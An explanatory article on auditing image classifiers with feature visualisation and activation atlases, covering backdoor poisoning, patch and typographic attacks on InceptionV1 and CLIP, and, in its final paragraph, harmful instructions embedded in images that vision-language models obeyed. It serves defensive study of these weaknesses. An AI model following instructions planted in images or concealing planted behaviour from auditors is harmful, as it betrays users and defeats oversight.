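# Using feature visualisation to find backdoors and adversarial weaknesses in image classifiers

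## What feature visualisation shows and what a security audit asks

Feature visualisation is a family of techniques for finding what a part of a neural network responds to. A program starts from a meaningless image and alters it step by step until the chosen part responds strongly. A person then looks for something recognisable in the result, such as fur or a wheel. Feature visualisation is part of interpretability research, which tries to explain in human terms how trained networks reach their outputs. Researchers usually apply it to image classifiers, which are networks that assign each picture to one class from a fixed list.

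*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the idea to neuroscience in the 1950s, when Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images, recorded from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular angle. Neuroscientists call such images the cell's preferred stimuli. With an artificial network, the experimenter can use calculus to work out how to change a picture to activate a neuron more strongly, instead of trying one picture after another. Erhan, Bengio and others introduced this search in 2009 as activation maximisation, a name many papers still use.

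Security is a concern because a classifier can respond to images in ways its owner doesn't know about. Someone who tampers with the training can plant a backdoor, a hidden association between a cue in an image and a wrong answer. Networks that nobody has tampered with have weak points too. Testing on a set of photographs reveals these faults only if the set happens to contain the right cue. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, therefore see a use for methods that construct inputs from scratch, but they also note that interpretability tools had so far found comparatively few previously unknown bugs.

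### From pixels to a class

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Layers of units then transform these numbers. A unit typically takes a weighted sum of values from the layer before it. Its output, called its activation, is that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training sets the weights using labelled photographs, which in this field usually come from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes ranging from dog breeds to ladles.

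Much of the early visualisation work used InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge. It is a convolutional network, so the same units run on every patch of the image and each produces a grid of activations. Researchers call such a unit a channel. The activations of all the channels in a layer at one position form an activation vector, perhaps 512 numbers long. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) reports that early layers respond to textures and simple patterns, middle layers to things many classes share, such as eyes or water, and the final layers to combinations close to the classes themselves. InceptionV1 computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of activations from the last of these layers. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities, and the most probable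 class is the network's answer.

### Searching for the image

To visualise a unit, the program begins with an image x of random noise and computes the unit's activation a(x). It then computes the gradient, a list that gives for every pixel how much a small change there would raise the activation, and moves all the pixels a small step in that direction:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ

Here ε is the step size. Visualisation changes the image while the weights stay fixed, whereas training uses the same calculus to change the weights for a fixed set of images. The search climbs to a nearby peak, but a higher one may exist elsewhere because the problem is non-convex (the landscape has many separate hills). This is still true of recent versions, such as the one in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025).

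This recipe fails on its own. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an image that strongly activates the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The network classifies the image as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained noise. Photographs make up a very small part of the space of possible images, so an unrestricted search can raise the activation with patterns that no camera would record. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, attribute the noise partly to operations inside the network that skip or merge neighbouring positions and so leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, but they say they do not fully understand the effect.

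Practitioners therefore subtract a penalty for unnatural images, and they ask that the activation stay high when the image moves a little. With both changes the program looks for

x* = arg maxₓ { average over τ of a(τ(x)) − λR(x) }

where τ is a small random shift, rotation or change of size, R(x) measures how unnatural the image is, and λ sets how much that counts. A common choice for R is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, which is large for noise. It is also large for edges, so the penalty discourages some perfectly real features along with the noise. An auditor has reason to care about this, since a trigger with sharp edges or a fine texture pays the same penalty.

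The random movements work against patterns that depend on exact pixel positions, since these lose their effect when the image shifts. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5 per cent either way, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. *SALVE* (2025) still uses a similar method, combining penalties on total variation and large pixel values with much the same movements. It visualises features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents a layer's activations using a few active features at a time.

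### What each way of drawing the image assumes

The parametrisation, the set of numbers that the program adjusts to draw the picture, also introduces assumptions about natural images. Adjusting the pixels directly adds no such assumptions, so it gives the noisiest results.

A Fourier version describes the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and adjusts the waves. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and the coarse waves carry most of the energy. The Fourier version therefore rescales the waves so that a step of a given size changes the broad layout more than the fine detail. Olah and colleagues explain that this doesn't move the peaks, but makes the search more likely to climb some of them than others.

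A compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, is a small network that takes the coordinates of a point and returns a colour. The program adjusts the network's weights instead of the picture. As *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) points out, nearby points then have to be somewhat similar in colour, and the picture cannot be more complicated than the network allows. The images have a smooth, flowing look. A given trigger can appear in them only if the network can draw it.

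Methods that use an image generator rely on the strongest assumption. Nguyen and colleagues trained a generator to turn a code of 4,096 numbers into something close to an ImageNet photograph, then searched for a code whose picture strongly activates the target unit. The pictures have natural colours and plausible overall shapes, but the search covers only what the generator can produce. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) object in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that nobody can separate the classifier's contribution from the generator's. An audit using this method could miss a strange trigger because the generator cannot produce it, or mistake a convincing object supplied by the generator for something the classifier has learned.

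Fel and colleagues developed MACO because the Fourier method, which worked on older networks, filled the images with high-frequency clutter on larger modern ones, such as vision transformers, however many random movements they applied. MACO fixes the strength of every wave at its average over natural photographs and changes only the phases, which determine where the waves line up. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) still found MACO's pictures repetitive and hard to interpret on such networks. Instead of maximising the activation, its method adjusts the image until its activations in the intermediate layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images, such as photographs of the class in question.

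A user study and other measures favoured VITAL for intelligibility. Its reference images are a drawback for finding a backdoor, though, because if the auditor has only clean photographs of the class, the method pulls the picture towards them and does nothing to bring out an unknown trigger. A method can therefore produce clearer pictures of what a class normally looks like and be worse at exposing what makes the network wrongly predict that class.

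### Units, classes, activation vectors and attribution maps

The same search can target a single unit anywhere in the network, which produces an image of a pattern that the unit detects. It can also target a class logit, which produces an image of something that raises the network's score for that class. Most researchers prefer the logit to the final probability because a search can raise a probability simply by making the other classes less likely. But Nguyen and colleagues note that an image with a high score for "hartebeest" is likely to score high for "impala" as well, so a class image may not show what distinguishes its class from others.

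Feature inversion searches for an image that would produce a given activation vector. The program maximises the dot product h · v, where v is the given vector and h is the current image's activation vector at some position. The objective often includes an extra factor that rewards h and v for pointing the same way. The vector v may come from one patch of one photograph or be an average over many. A caricature is an image that exaggerates the activation vectors of a single photograph.

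Attribution maps, also known as saliency maps, are a different family of methods that mark the places in a given image that most influenced a given output. One simple version takes the dot product of the activation vector h at each position with the gradient of the class logit with respect to h, written h · ∇ₕ logit. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attribution, which concerns how a network responds to an individual sample, from feature visualisation, which concerns the general sensitivity of a unit. Because an attribution map always needs an input to explain, maps of clean photographs can reveal nothing about a trigger that none of them contains. An auditor who had a photograph with the trigger would already have done most of the work of finding it.

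### Backdoors, triggers and adversarial inputs

A backdoored classifier behaves normally on ordinary images but assigns images containing a trigger to a target class chosen by the attacker. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write T(x; τ) for the image x with the trigger τ added. The attack success rate is the probability that the network assigns T(x; τ) to the target class, with x drawn from the test images. An attacker wants a high success rate and unchanged accuracy on clean images, since a drop in accuracy would reveal the tampering.

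Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, names BadNets (Gu and colleagues, 2017) as the first such attack. Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of the training images and relabelled them as the target class, so the network learned to associate the patch with that class. An attacker may need to alter very few images. Casper and colleagues planted patch backdoors in an ImageNet classifier by altering one training image in every 3,000. After they had planted twelve backdoors of several kinds, the classifier's accuracy on clean images had fallen by 2.9 percentage points. Other attackers leave the labels correct and alter the images too subtly for a human checker to notice, or edit the weights of a trained network instead of poisoning its data.

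Triggers vary a great deal, and the variety affects what a visualisation could hope to show:

- A patch is a small picture that the attacker pastes into the scene, such as a white square or an emoji.
- A style trigger changes the look of the whole image, for example by giving every surface the texture of wood grain.
- A natural-object trigger is a real thing that happens to be in the photograph. Casper and colleagues made a network label photographs that contain a fork as cicadas, and for this they changed only labels, on about one image in every 1,500.
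- An imperceptible trigger may be a faint overlay, a slight warping of the image, or a hidden signal that differs from one image to the next.

Some triggers work on any image, while others work only on images of one source class, so the network errs only when that class and the trigger appear together. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) distinguishes input-space triggers, which are plain patterns like the white patch, from feature-space triggers, which are produced by more complex transformations of the input.

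Feature visualisation is most likely to find a trigger that is visible and the same every time. Abbasi and colleagues report that better-hidden triggers often become more fragile under strong transformations of the image. The visualiser applies random transformations at each step, so the averaging that removes noise could also remove traces of a faint trigger. If the trigger differs for every input, there is no single pattern to find. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that imperceptible triggers are the most worrying for security, but they chose visible ones because they wanted to test tools for human inspectors. Success on visible triggers is weak evidence that a tool would find hidden ones.

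An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often too small to notice, that makes an untampered network misclassify it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the search for such an input is activation maximisation with a different starting point. If the search starts from a photograph of a school bus instead of random noise and raises the score for "ostrich", the network soon classifies the image as an ostrich, while a person still sees the bus. An adversarial patch confines the change to a small region, but the change can be conspicuous. The attacker optimises the patch over many background images, positions and random transformations so that it still works in a new scene.

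An adversarial patch and a backdoor's patch trigger can look alike because both make a classifier assign many different images to one class. An attacker plants the response to a trigger during training, whereas an adversarial patch exploits what a network learned without tampering. An auditor who finds a patch that makes the classifier label any image as a goose has found a weakness worth repairing, but has not yet shown that anyone planted it.

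### The auditor's position

*DeBackdoor* (2025) describes a common situation in which a developer receives one model from an untrusted supplier, together with a few clean samples, and must decide before deployment whether the model is safe. The supplier controlled the training and could have planted a backdoor by any method. The developer can only submit images to the model and see its outputs. Feature visualisation needs access to the weights as well, because the gradient depends on them. The auditor in most visualisation studies therefore has the weights but does not know the trigger, and in a real case would not know the target class either.

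Strange pictures would be easier to judge if the auditor had a reference model known or assumed to be clean, but often none exists. Strange pictures are also common in clean networks. Olah and colleagues show a unit of InceptionV1, a network nobody had tampered with, that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. A cautious auditor who saw the same picture in a suspect model might well take it for a sign of sabotage.

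The supplier may also prepare for the audit. Geirhos and colleagues consider a company that wants to hide part of its model's behaviour from a regulator who relies on feature visualisation, though they leave open whether the scenario will become realistic.

An audit can set itself any of three tasks, and a method may succeed at one while it fails at the others.

**Deciding whether a network is backdoored.** The method gives a yes or no answer for each model. The relevant measures are the share of backdoored models it detects and the share of clean models it wrongly flags. A method may do this well from statistical traces without indicating what the trigger looks like.

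**Recognising affected inputs.** The task here is to stop images that carry the trigger once the network is in use. Abbasi and colleagues describe detectors that corrupt each incoming image in controlled ways and check whether the prediction stays consistent. Such a detector can examine the trigger when it appears in an incoming image, whereas someone inspecting the network before deployment has to find the trigger without any example.

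**Naming the trigger.** The auditor wants to describe the trigger in words, such as "a fork" or "a green star", so that people can search the training data for it and test the suspicion on real photographs. Feature visualisation seems better suited to this than to the other two tasks, since its output is a picture that a person can try to recognise. Trigger reconstruction, which searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier put many different images in one class, also aims to find the trigger, but its output may be a smudge that activates the backdoor without resembling anything.

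Görgün and colleagues needed about 40 seconds to generate a class image, so a full set for the 1,000 ImageNet classes would take around eleven hours on their equipment. It is harder to look through a thousand odd pictures and find the one that looks odd because of a backdoor or other weakness.

### How a class image can miss a trigger

It may seem that a picture of the target class must contain the trigger, because the trigger is such powerful evidence for that class. A small example shows why it need not. Let a be the strength of the class's ordinary feature in an image, say the plumage of a goose, and let b be the strength of the trigger, each between 0 and 1. Suppose that the network responds to whichever gives more evidence:

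logit = max(2a, 3b)

The trigger is the stronger cue, since b = 1 gives a logit of 3 whatever the value of a, while plumage alone gives at most 2. Suppose the search starts from an image with a = 0.5 and b = 0.1. The two terms are 1.0 and 0.3, so the logit is 1.0. A slight increase in a raises the logit, but a slight increase in b has no effect because 3b stays below 2a. The gradient for b is therefore zero. The search raises a until it reaches 1 and stops there, with a logit of 2 and b still at 0.1. At that point b would have to exceed two thirds to affect the logit, which is too far from 0.1 for a small step to reach. The auditor gets a picture of a goose with no sign of the trigger.

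The result depends on the starting point. If the search starts from a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, the terms are 1.0 and 1.2, so it raises only b and the trigger appears. Repeating the search from different noise may still miss the trigger, because Nguyen and colleagues report that different random starts often converge to similar images. Olah and colleagues instead make several images at once and reward them for differing from one another. For one unit, a single image had suggested the top of a dog's head, but the varied set suggested fur texture in general. The reward can also force unrelated details into the images, which an auditor might mistake for a trigger.

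A perfect search could miss the trigger too, because of the penalty on unnatural images. Suppose a full-strength trigger incurs a penalty of 1.5 and the plumage incurs none. The trigger then scores 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 against 2 for the plumage, so the highest-scoring image is the harmless one.

It is less clear how closely real networks resemble the example. If the logit were 2a + 3b, the search would raise both features and the trigger would appear. InceptionV1 does compute its logits as weighted sums of the final layer's activations, which supports the sum as a model. But the units that feed this layer output zero whenever their weighted input is negative, and they then pass on no gradient. A trigger detector that outputs zero at the start of the search can therefore stay at zero to the end, much as b does in the example. It may help to start from photographs of other classes, where the ordinary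 feature is weak. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.1, the faint trace of the trigger outweighs the plumage, and the search moves towards the trigger.

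## Weak points found by eye in InceptionV1: the activation atlas of 2019

A search for images that excite one unit or one class may miss a feature that the network relies on. Shan Carter of Google and four co-authors at Google and OpenAI instead recorded how a network responds to a very large number of real photographs, then made images of the most common responses. Their March 2019 article, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, presents each layer of InceptionV1 as a map of these small synthetic pictures. Some of the pictures led them to faults in the network, which nobody had tampered with.

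### Building the atlas

Carter and his co-authors thought single units were the wrong thing to study, because a network rarely uses one alone. They compared units to the letters of the alphabet, which tell you less about English than its common words do. To find the common combinations, they ran one million ImageNet training images through InceptionV1 and recorded the activation vector at one random position in each, avoiding the edges. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020), which reuses this sampling, explains that always choosing the centre would over-represent whatever usually appears in the middle of a photograph.

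A program called UMAP then reduced the vectors to points on a flat surface, keeping similar vectors close together where it could. The researchers drew a grid over the points, averaged the vectors in each cell and used feature inversion to make an image for each average. For a cell with average v, the search looks for an image whose activation vector h gives a high value of

(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ = (h · v) cosⁿθ

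where θ is the angle between h and v. *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019), a study that used atlases to examine the effect of network width, raises the angle term to the fourth power.

To see what the angle term does, suppose v has length 1. One candidate image produces a vector of length 10 at 60 degrees to v, so its dot product with v is 5. Another produces a vector of length 4 in the same direction as v, so its dot product is 4. The first image scores higher on the plain dot product, although much of its activation is unrelated to v. With the angle term and n = 4, the first image scores 5 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.3, and the second still scores 4. The angle term therefore discourages images full of features that the cell doesn't contain. Such images could easily mislead someone reading the map by eye.

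Each cell is also labelled with the class it most supports. To find that class, the researchers calculated h · ∇ₕ logit, the product used in simple attribution maps, for every class and averaged it over all the vectors in the cell. For example, if two units have activations of 3 and 1, and the class logit changes by 0.5 and −1 when their respective activations increase by 1, the attribution is 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 0.5. In the last layer before the logits, the relation between activations and logits is linear. In earlier layers, the formula approximates all the later layers as linear, and in the earliest ones the attributions are so small that the top classes are fairly arbitrary.

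The atlas of a middle layer has regions for animal heads, fur, water, fruit and people. It also has many text detectors, which help with classes such as "menu" (written words later proved to be a weak point of another network, CLIP). Classes share these features. Windows, a crane and water all support "fireboat", but the windows support "streetcar" even more strongly. The network is supposed to work this way, so a feature that serves two classes is not a fault in itself.

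### Air tanks, stitching and noodles

To find out how the network separates two similar classes, Carter and colleagues kept only the activation vectors with a large attribution to either class. They placed each vector from left to right according to the difference between its two attributions, and grouped similar vectors vertically. This filter could keep a vector that mainly supports a third class, which would have been removed if they had kept only vectors whose strongest attribution was to one of the two classes. All three odd pictures they describe point to a third class.

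Carter and colleagues compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver" and found something round, shiny and metallic on the scuba side, with a strong attribution to "steam locomotive". The network seemed to be using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. When they compared the grey whale with the great white shark, the shark side had a picture like the red stitching of a baseball. One detector appeared to respond both to stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink gums. They call such detectors "multi-use" features.

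In a comparison of "wok" with "frying pan", noodles turned up on the wok side, with a strong attribution to "carbonara". The network confuses stitching with teeth because they look alike, but the noodle result suggests that the training set had more pictures of noodles in woks than in frying pans. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* also distinguishes the two errors, since the network can recognise noodles perfectly well and still be wrong to treat them as evidence about the pan. OpenAI considered the noodles more interesting because problems of fairness and bias can have the same structure.

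The researchers then tested their interpretation by pasting the suspected object into a photograph. A small baseball in a picture of a grey whale changed the top answer to "great white shark", but a larger one changed it to "baseball". Both results can come from one stitching detector. As an invented example, suppose the whale photograph gives logits of 10 for whale, 9 for shark and 2 for baseball, and that an amount s of stitching adds 2s to shark and 4s to baseball. Shark overtakes whale once s passes 0.5, and baseball overtakes shark once s passes 3.5, so the attack works only between those two values. An auditor who tried only one large patch would miss the fault, because the network would correctly report a baseball.

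### How often the patches worked

Three photographs could be lucky picks, so the researchers tried ten patches for each pair of classes on 1,000 ImageNet training images of the original class. The patches changed the classification to the target class in about 2 in 5 images. The rate rose to about 1 in 2 when the researchers could also choose the best of the four corners and the most effective size. The higher rate applies to an attacker who can try several placements and keep the best, so it is less informative about how a patch would perform in a fixed position.

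Individual results vary widely around the averages. OpenAI reports 45 per cent for noodles and up to 93 per cent for some of the patches that exploit a multi-use detector. Because a pasted object might work merely by covering part of the whale, Carter and colleagues compared every patch with a patch of random noise. This is a sensible check on that explanation, but it doesn't show whether a photograph of an unrelated object, such as a teapot, would also have pushed the answer towards "shark". Using unrelated objects as controls would have been a harder test of the claim about stitching.

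Co-author Chris Olah admits in MacSurfer's *Shark or Baseball?*, the text of a WIRED article, that a frequent worry in interpretability is that "maybe you're fooling yourself". The pasted patches partly address that worry, because the network's response to them doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the atlas. Carter says in VentureBeat's *OpenAI and Google detail activation atlases* that the team had not known about such a flaw before the atlas revealed it. This makes it a discovery, whereas many demonstrations of interpretability tools recover something the researchers already knew or had planted.

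*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) acknowledges that it tested one model on selected examples, that many comparisons between classes yield no patch that fools the model, and that many odd pictures in the atlas have no effect. Adversarial patches made by optimisation work far more reliably, and according to the paper, a different approach would probably be better for finding weak points systematically. ImageNet's 1,000 classes make 499,500 pairs, so comparing them all by hand would take more than 8,000 hours at one minute each. Later researchers automated the search, as in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022).

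*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) offers some evidence on whether such faults are unique to InceptionV1. The researchers described units of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes with logical formulas such as "water and not blue", built from concepts that people had labelled in a set of images. Of the 128 units they inspected, 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated concepts. They used the formulas to edit photographs by hand, then tested the edited pictures on three other networks as well. Turning the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole changed the answer to "grotto" in many of the models, which suggests a bias in the shared training data. Pasting an igloo into a corridor produced "clean room" in the original network, but not in all the others. A unit that responds to unrelated concepts may therefore be an accident of one network's training, and an auditor can't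 assume that a list of patches known to fool one model will cover the next.

### Whether people agree on what they see

Carter and colleagues read the atlas themselves, so their study doesn't measure how reliably other people would recognise the pictures. The most systematic later test comes from medicine. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) made atlases of a vision transformer that classifies microscope images of tissue. They laid out the activations on a 10 × 10 grid for nine types of bowel tissue and on a larger grid for cancers. Four pathologists then independently named the class they saw in each synthetic image.

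The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.58 for the atlas of tissue types. The pathologists reached 0.75 on real tissue images but only 0.31 on class images. For atlases of cancers, kappa was 0.82 with a few broad classes and 0.11 with eleven narrow ones. The journal version, *Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology* (2026), advises caution about a subclass estimate that excludes more than half of the atlas images because they were marked uncertain.

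Readers can agree and still be wrong, and the study didn't test whether an atlas exposes errors. But its results do suggest that averaged activations can be easier to read than class images, at least for this network. They also suggest that readers are likely to struggle when a misleading feature resembles the features around it. The baseball was easy to notice because it looked nothing like the rest of the shark's atlas. If the misleading feature had been a slightly different kind of fin, careful readers might well have disagreed about whether it was there.

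### Triggers missing from the photographs

Planted triggers are a more basic problem for atlases, as they are for attribution maps. Each image in an atlas is made from an average of activations that the sampled photographs produced. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) cites the example of a street-sign classifier that labels a stop sign as a speed limit when it has a special sticker on it. If the auditor's photographs include no sticker, the sample contains no activations produced by one, so feature inversion can't reconstruct it, even if the auditor uses ten million clean photographs instead of one million.

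The auditor would have a better chance with the poisoned training data, but a supplier has little reason to hand it over. Casper and colleagues altered one image in 3,000. At that rate, a million images would include about 333 with the trigger. The atlas samples one position per image, so if the trigger affected a tenth of the positions in each image, about 33 of the million vectors would show it. UMAP might place those vectors in their own cell, where they would produce a strange picture. If they shared a cell with hundreds of ordinary vectors, averaging would hide them. Carter and colleagues warn that a badly chosen grid can hide important features in this way.

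An atlas may be better at revealing triggers that are natural objects. The forks that Casper and colleagues used as a trigger for "cicada" also appear in ordinary photographs, so a clean sample could contain activations for forks. Because the attribution formula uses the suspect network's own weights, it might place a fork in the atlas for "cicada", much as it placed a baseball in the one for "great white shark". A backdoor that needs two ordinary things in the same picture could still go unnoticed. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that an atlas loses information about how features combine, so it gives little help in thinking about new combinations.

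### Comparing two atlases

Carter and colleagues found that comparing the atlases of two slightly different models reveals very little, so an auditor with a clean reference model can't rely on looking for a picture that appears in only one atlas. UMAP is designed to keep neighbours together, but a group's position has no fixed meaning, so fur may be at the top left of one map and the bottom right of another. The same thing happens with two layers of a single network. The vectors are also hard to compare directly. *Emblaze* (2022) points out that two models usually have very different feature axes even if they learned from the same data, so the seventeenth number in one model's vector need not correspond to the seventeenth in the other's.

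Running the same photographs through both models links their maps, because each photograph then has a place on both. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) describes starting UMAP from the same coordinates for every layer so that the layouts stay comparable. In *TopoAlign*, Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) replace the grid with a graph for each model, in which every node is a cluster of inputs with similar activations. They connect nodes across the two graphs if the nodes share inputs, then arrange both graphs together so that matching regions fall in similar places. In one example, they compare a language model after two and six rounds of further training, and can see which clusters have split or merged.

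An auditor could use the same approach to compare how an image classifier organises the photographs supplied to it before and after an untrusted party has had access to the network. But a careful attacker leaves the network's behaviour on clean photographs almost unchanged, so the two graphs could match closely even if the network contained a backdoor.

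## Written words that mislead CLIP

InceptionV1 confused baseball stitching with a shark's teeth because they look alike. CLIP, an image model that OpenAI announced in January 2021, can also confuse things that look different but have the same meaning, such as a pizza and the word "pizza". If someone writes that word several times across a photograph of a chihuahua, CLIP may classify the dog as a pizza. Researchers call this a typographic attack. The team that first described it had been examining CLIP's units with feature visualisation and other tools.

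### How CLIP classifies an image

OpenAI trained CLIP on images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. The model has an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training makes the embeddings of an image and its own caption similar, and those of mismatched pairs less so. If u is the image's embedding and v the caption's, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

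sim = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

To use CLIP as a classifier, a person writes a caption for each class, such as "A photo of a tabby cat", and picks the class whose caption is most similar to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no training on labelled examples of the classes. Researchers can also train a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes each class score as a weighted sum of the image encoder's activations.

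CLIP learned to read text in images, though nobody set out to teach it to. Captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as those on a shop sign or book cover, so reading helps the image encoder match images to their captions.

### Units that respond to a thing and its name

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the last convolutional layer of four CLIP models, concentrating on a medium-sized one. They studied each unit using feature visualisations, dataset examples (the existing images that excite the unit most) and the English words that excite it most when rendered as images. One unit responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. By contrast, a person-detecting unit in InceptionV1 did not respond significantly to text or to drawings of faces.

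The team called such units multimodal neurons, after neurons in the human brain that respond to both a particular person's photograph and their written name. They checked a sample of 50 units and judged 76 per cent interpretable, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 64 to 88. Another 18 per cent responded to several unrelated things. Multimodal neurons can also arise without joint training on images and text. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* describes one in GPT-J, a language model that received images through a single added layer. This neuron was most active for pictures of water, and made words such as "swim" more likely in the model's output.

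A unit that responds to both spiders and writing is hard to visualise. An ordinary search may draw a jumble of the two, or show only one of them. Goh and colleagues therefore developed faceted feature visualisation, which steers the search towards a chosen theme, such as text or faces. They first train a small classifier to distinguish images of that theme from ordinary ones by their activations in an early layer. The program then looks for an image x that maximises

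f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g(x) is the list of early activations, f is the rest of the network up to the chosen unit, w holds the small classifier's weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The first term is the unit's activation. The second term is larger when early activations match the theme, with each activation weighted by how much it affects the unit. Without the gradient ∇f, the program could increase the second term by drawing lettering that doesn't affect the unit.

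However, an auditor has to choose the theme. The text version of a picture shows what writing the unit responds to, but only someone who already suspects that the unit responds to writing will ask for it. Goh and colleagues also struggled to make feature visualisation work on the largest CLIP models, and couldn't explain why. A survey of units can also miss things that the model can recognise. OpenAI found that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, but they never found a San Francisco unit or a convincing combination of units that represented the city.

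### From the units to an attack

One unit in the medium-sized model responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". A classifier that relies on this unit to recognise piggy banks cannot distinguish between the two using the unit's activation alone.

Suppose the score for "poodle" is 3d and the score for "piggy bank" is 4m, where d and m are the activations of a dog unit and the finance unit. For a plain photograph of a poodle, d = 1 and m = 0, so the scores are 3 and 0. If dollar signs drawn over the photograph raise m to 1, the "piggy bank" score rises to 4, while the "poodle" score stays at 3 because the dog unit is as active as before. OpenAI got its model to classify a dog as a piggy bank by adding dollar signs in this way.

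Goh and colleagues present the attack as a prediction from the units, which react so strongly to text that handwriting alone might fool the model. The article's list of contributions gives a slightly different account, in which Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first observed that it was learning to read, and proposed the attacks after the team discovered that it used text to classify images. He may have noticed the reading from the model's outputs. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found the Spider-Man unit in dataset examples, so that discovery didn't start from a synthesised picture either.

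### How often the words worked

For their main test, Goh and colleagues wrote a word eight times on each of 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, always in the same font and at the same positions. They classified the images with linear probes, which had been right on 74.2 per cent of them before the words were added. An attack succeeded if it changed the top answer to the intended class. In the chihuahua example, the probability of "pizza" reached 83.7 per cent, while "Chihuahua" fell from 17.5 to 1.5 per cent.

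| Written text | Intended class | How the team found the text | Success rate | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | looking through units | 95.4% | 7.6% |
| shark | great white shark | searching class names | 62.2% | 8.3% |
| meow | Siamese cat | looking through units | 46.5% | 8.4% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | looking through units | 36.4% | 7.0% |

The team measured these rates on words it had picked because they worked, so an arbitrary word would probably fool the model less often. Of the nine attacks, the team found three by looking through the units by hand. It found the other six (rifle, pizza, radio, iPod, shark and library) with an automatic search through ImageNet's class names for short ones that fooled the model.

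The researchers also photographed common objects with handwritten labels on them. The label often changed the classification, but they give no success rate and call these photographs a proof of concept. *SCAM* (2025) later provided a dataset of photographs, each showing an object with an unrelated handwritten word on a sticky note. It also includes a second version of the photographs without the words and a third with the words added back digitally. Comparing the versions helps separate the effect of the word from the effect of paper covering part of the object.

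### What the pictures added

Testing CLIP without examining its units could have found most of these attacks. The search through class names used only the model's outputs, and it produced the most effective attack. Goh and colleagues report a top success rate of 97 per cent, higher than any of the three attacks that came from the units, so it must belong to one of the class names. A tester could also have written each of 10,000 dictionary words on 100 photographs. That would have taken a million classifications, no more than the activation atlas needed, and would very likely have found "trash".

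Examining the units turned up text that a tester might not have thought of, such as "$$$", which isn't in a dictionary, and "meow", which isn't the name of any class. It also gave a reason for the failure, so an auditor would know to expect it in other classes and to try symbols and associated words as well as names. But these findings came from dataset examples and words drawn as images as well as from synthesised pictures, and the study doesn't measure what each contributed.

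In one case, the researchers clearly learned something new from a synthesised picture. When they visualised a unit that responds to South Africa, the image contained the word "Imbewu", the title of a South African television drama that none of them knew. So feature visualisation might also reveal a written trigger that nobody thought to test, provided that a single unit responds to it strongly enough.

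### Newer models have the same weakness

Larger versions of CLIP still make this mistake. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested five open models trained on a public collection of about two billion image and caption pairs. On average, the models correctly classified 81.5 per cent of ordinary photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, but only 57.7 per cent of similar photographs to which an image-editing program had added the name of a wrong class, for instance as a neon sign or billboard. On 171 photographs of everyday objects with misleading sticky notes, accuracy was 45.6 per cent.

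Using a larger model gives little protection against typographic attacks. The results in *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) imply that the smallest of the five models tested correctly classified 56.3 per cent of the images in RTA-100, a benchmark of these attacks, while the largest managed 61.0 per cent and the second largest only 50.0 per cent.

Many larger systems use CLIP or a similar encoder to process images, and researchers also use CLIP to evaluate feature visualisations. *SCAM* reports that large vision-language models, which combine an image encoder with a language model, lose accuracy on its photographs too. A related problem arises when such a model reads the words correctly and then follows them as instructions. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) put harmful instructions into images, and 22 per cent of them worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8 per cent on GPT-4o. The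 same instructions worked more often as ordinary text.

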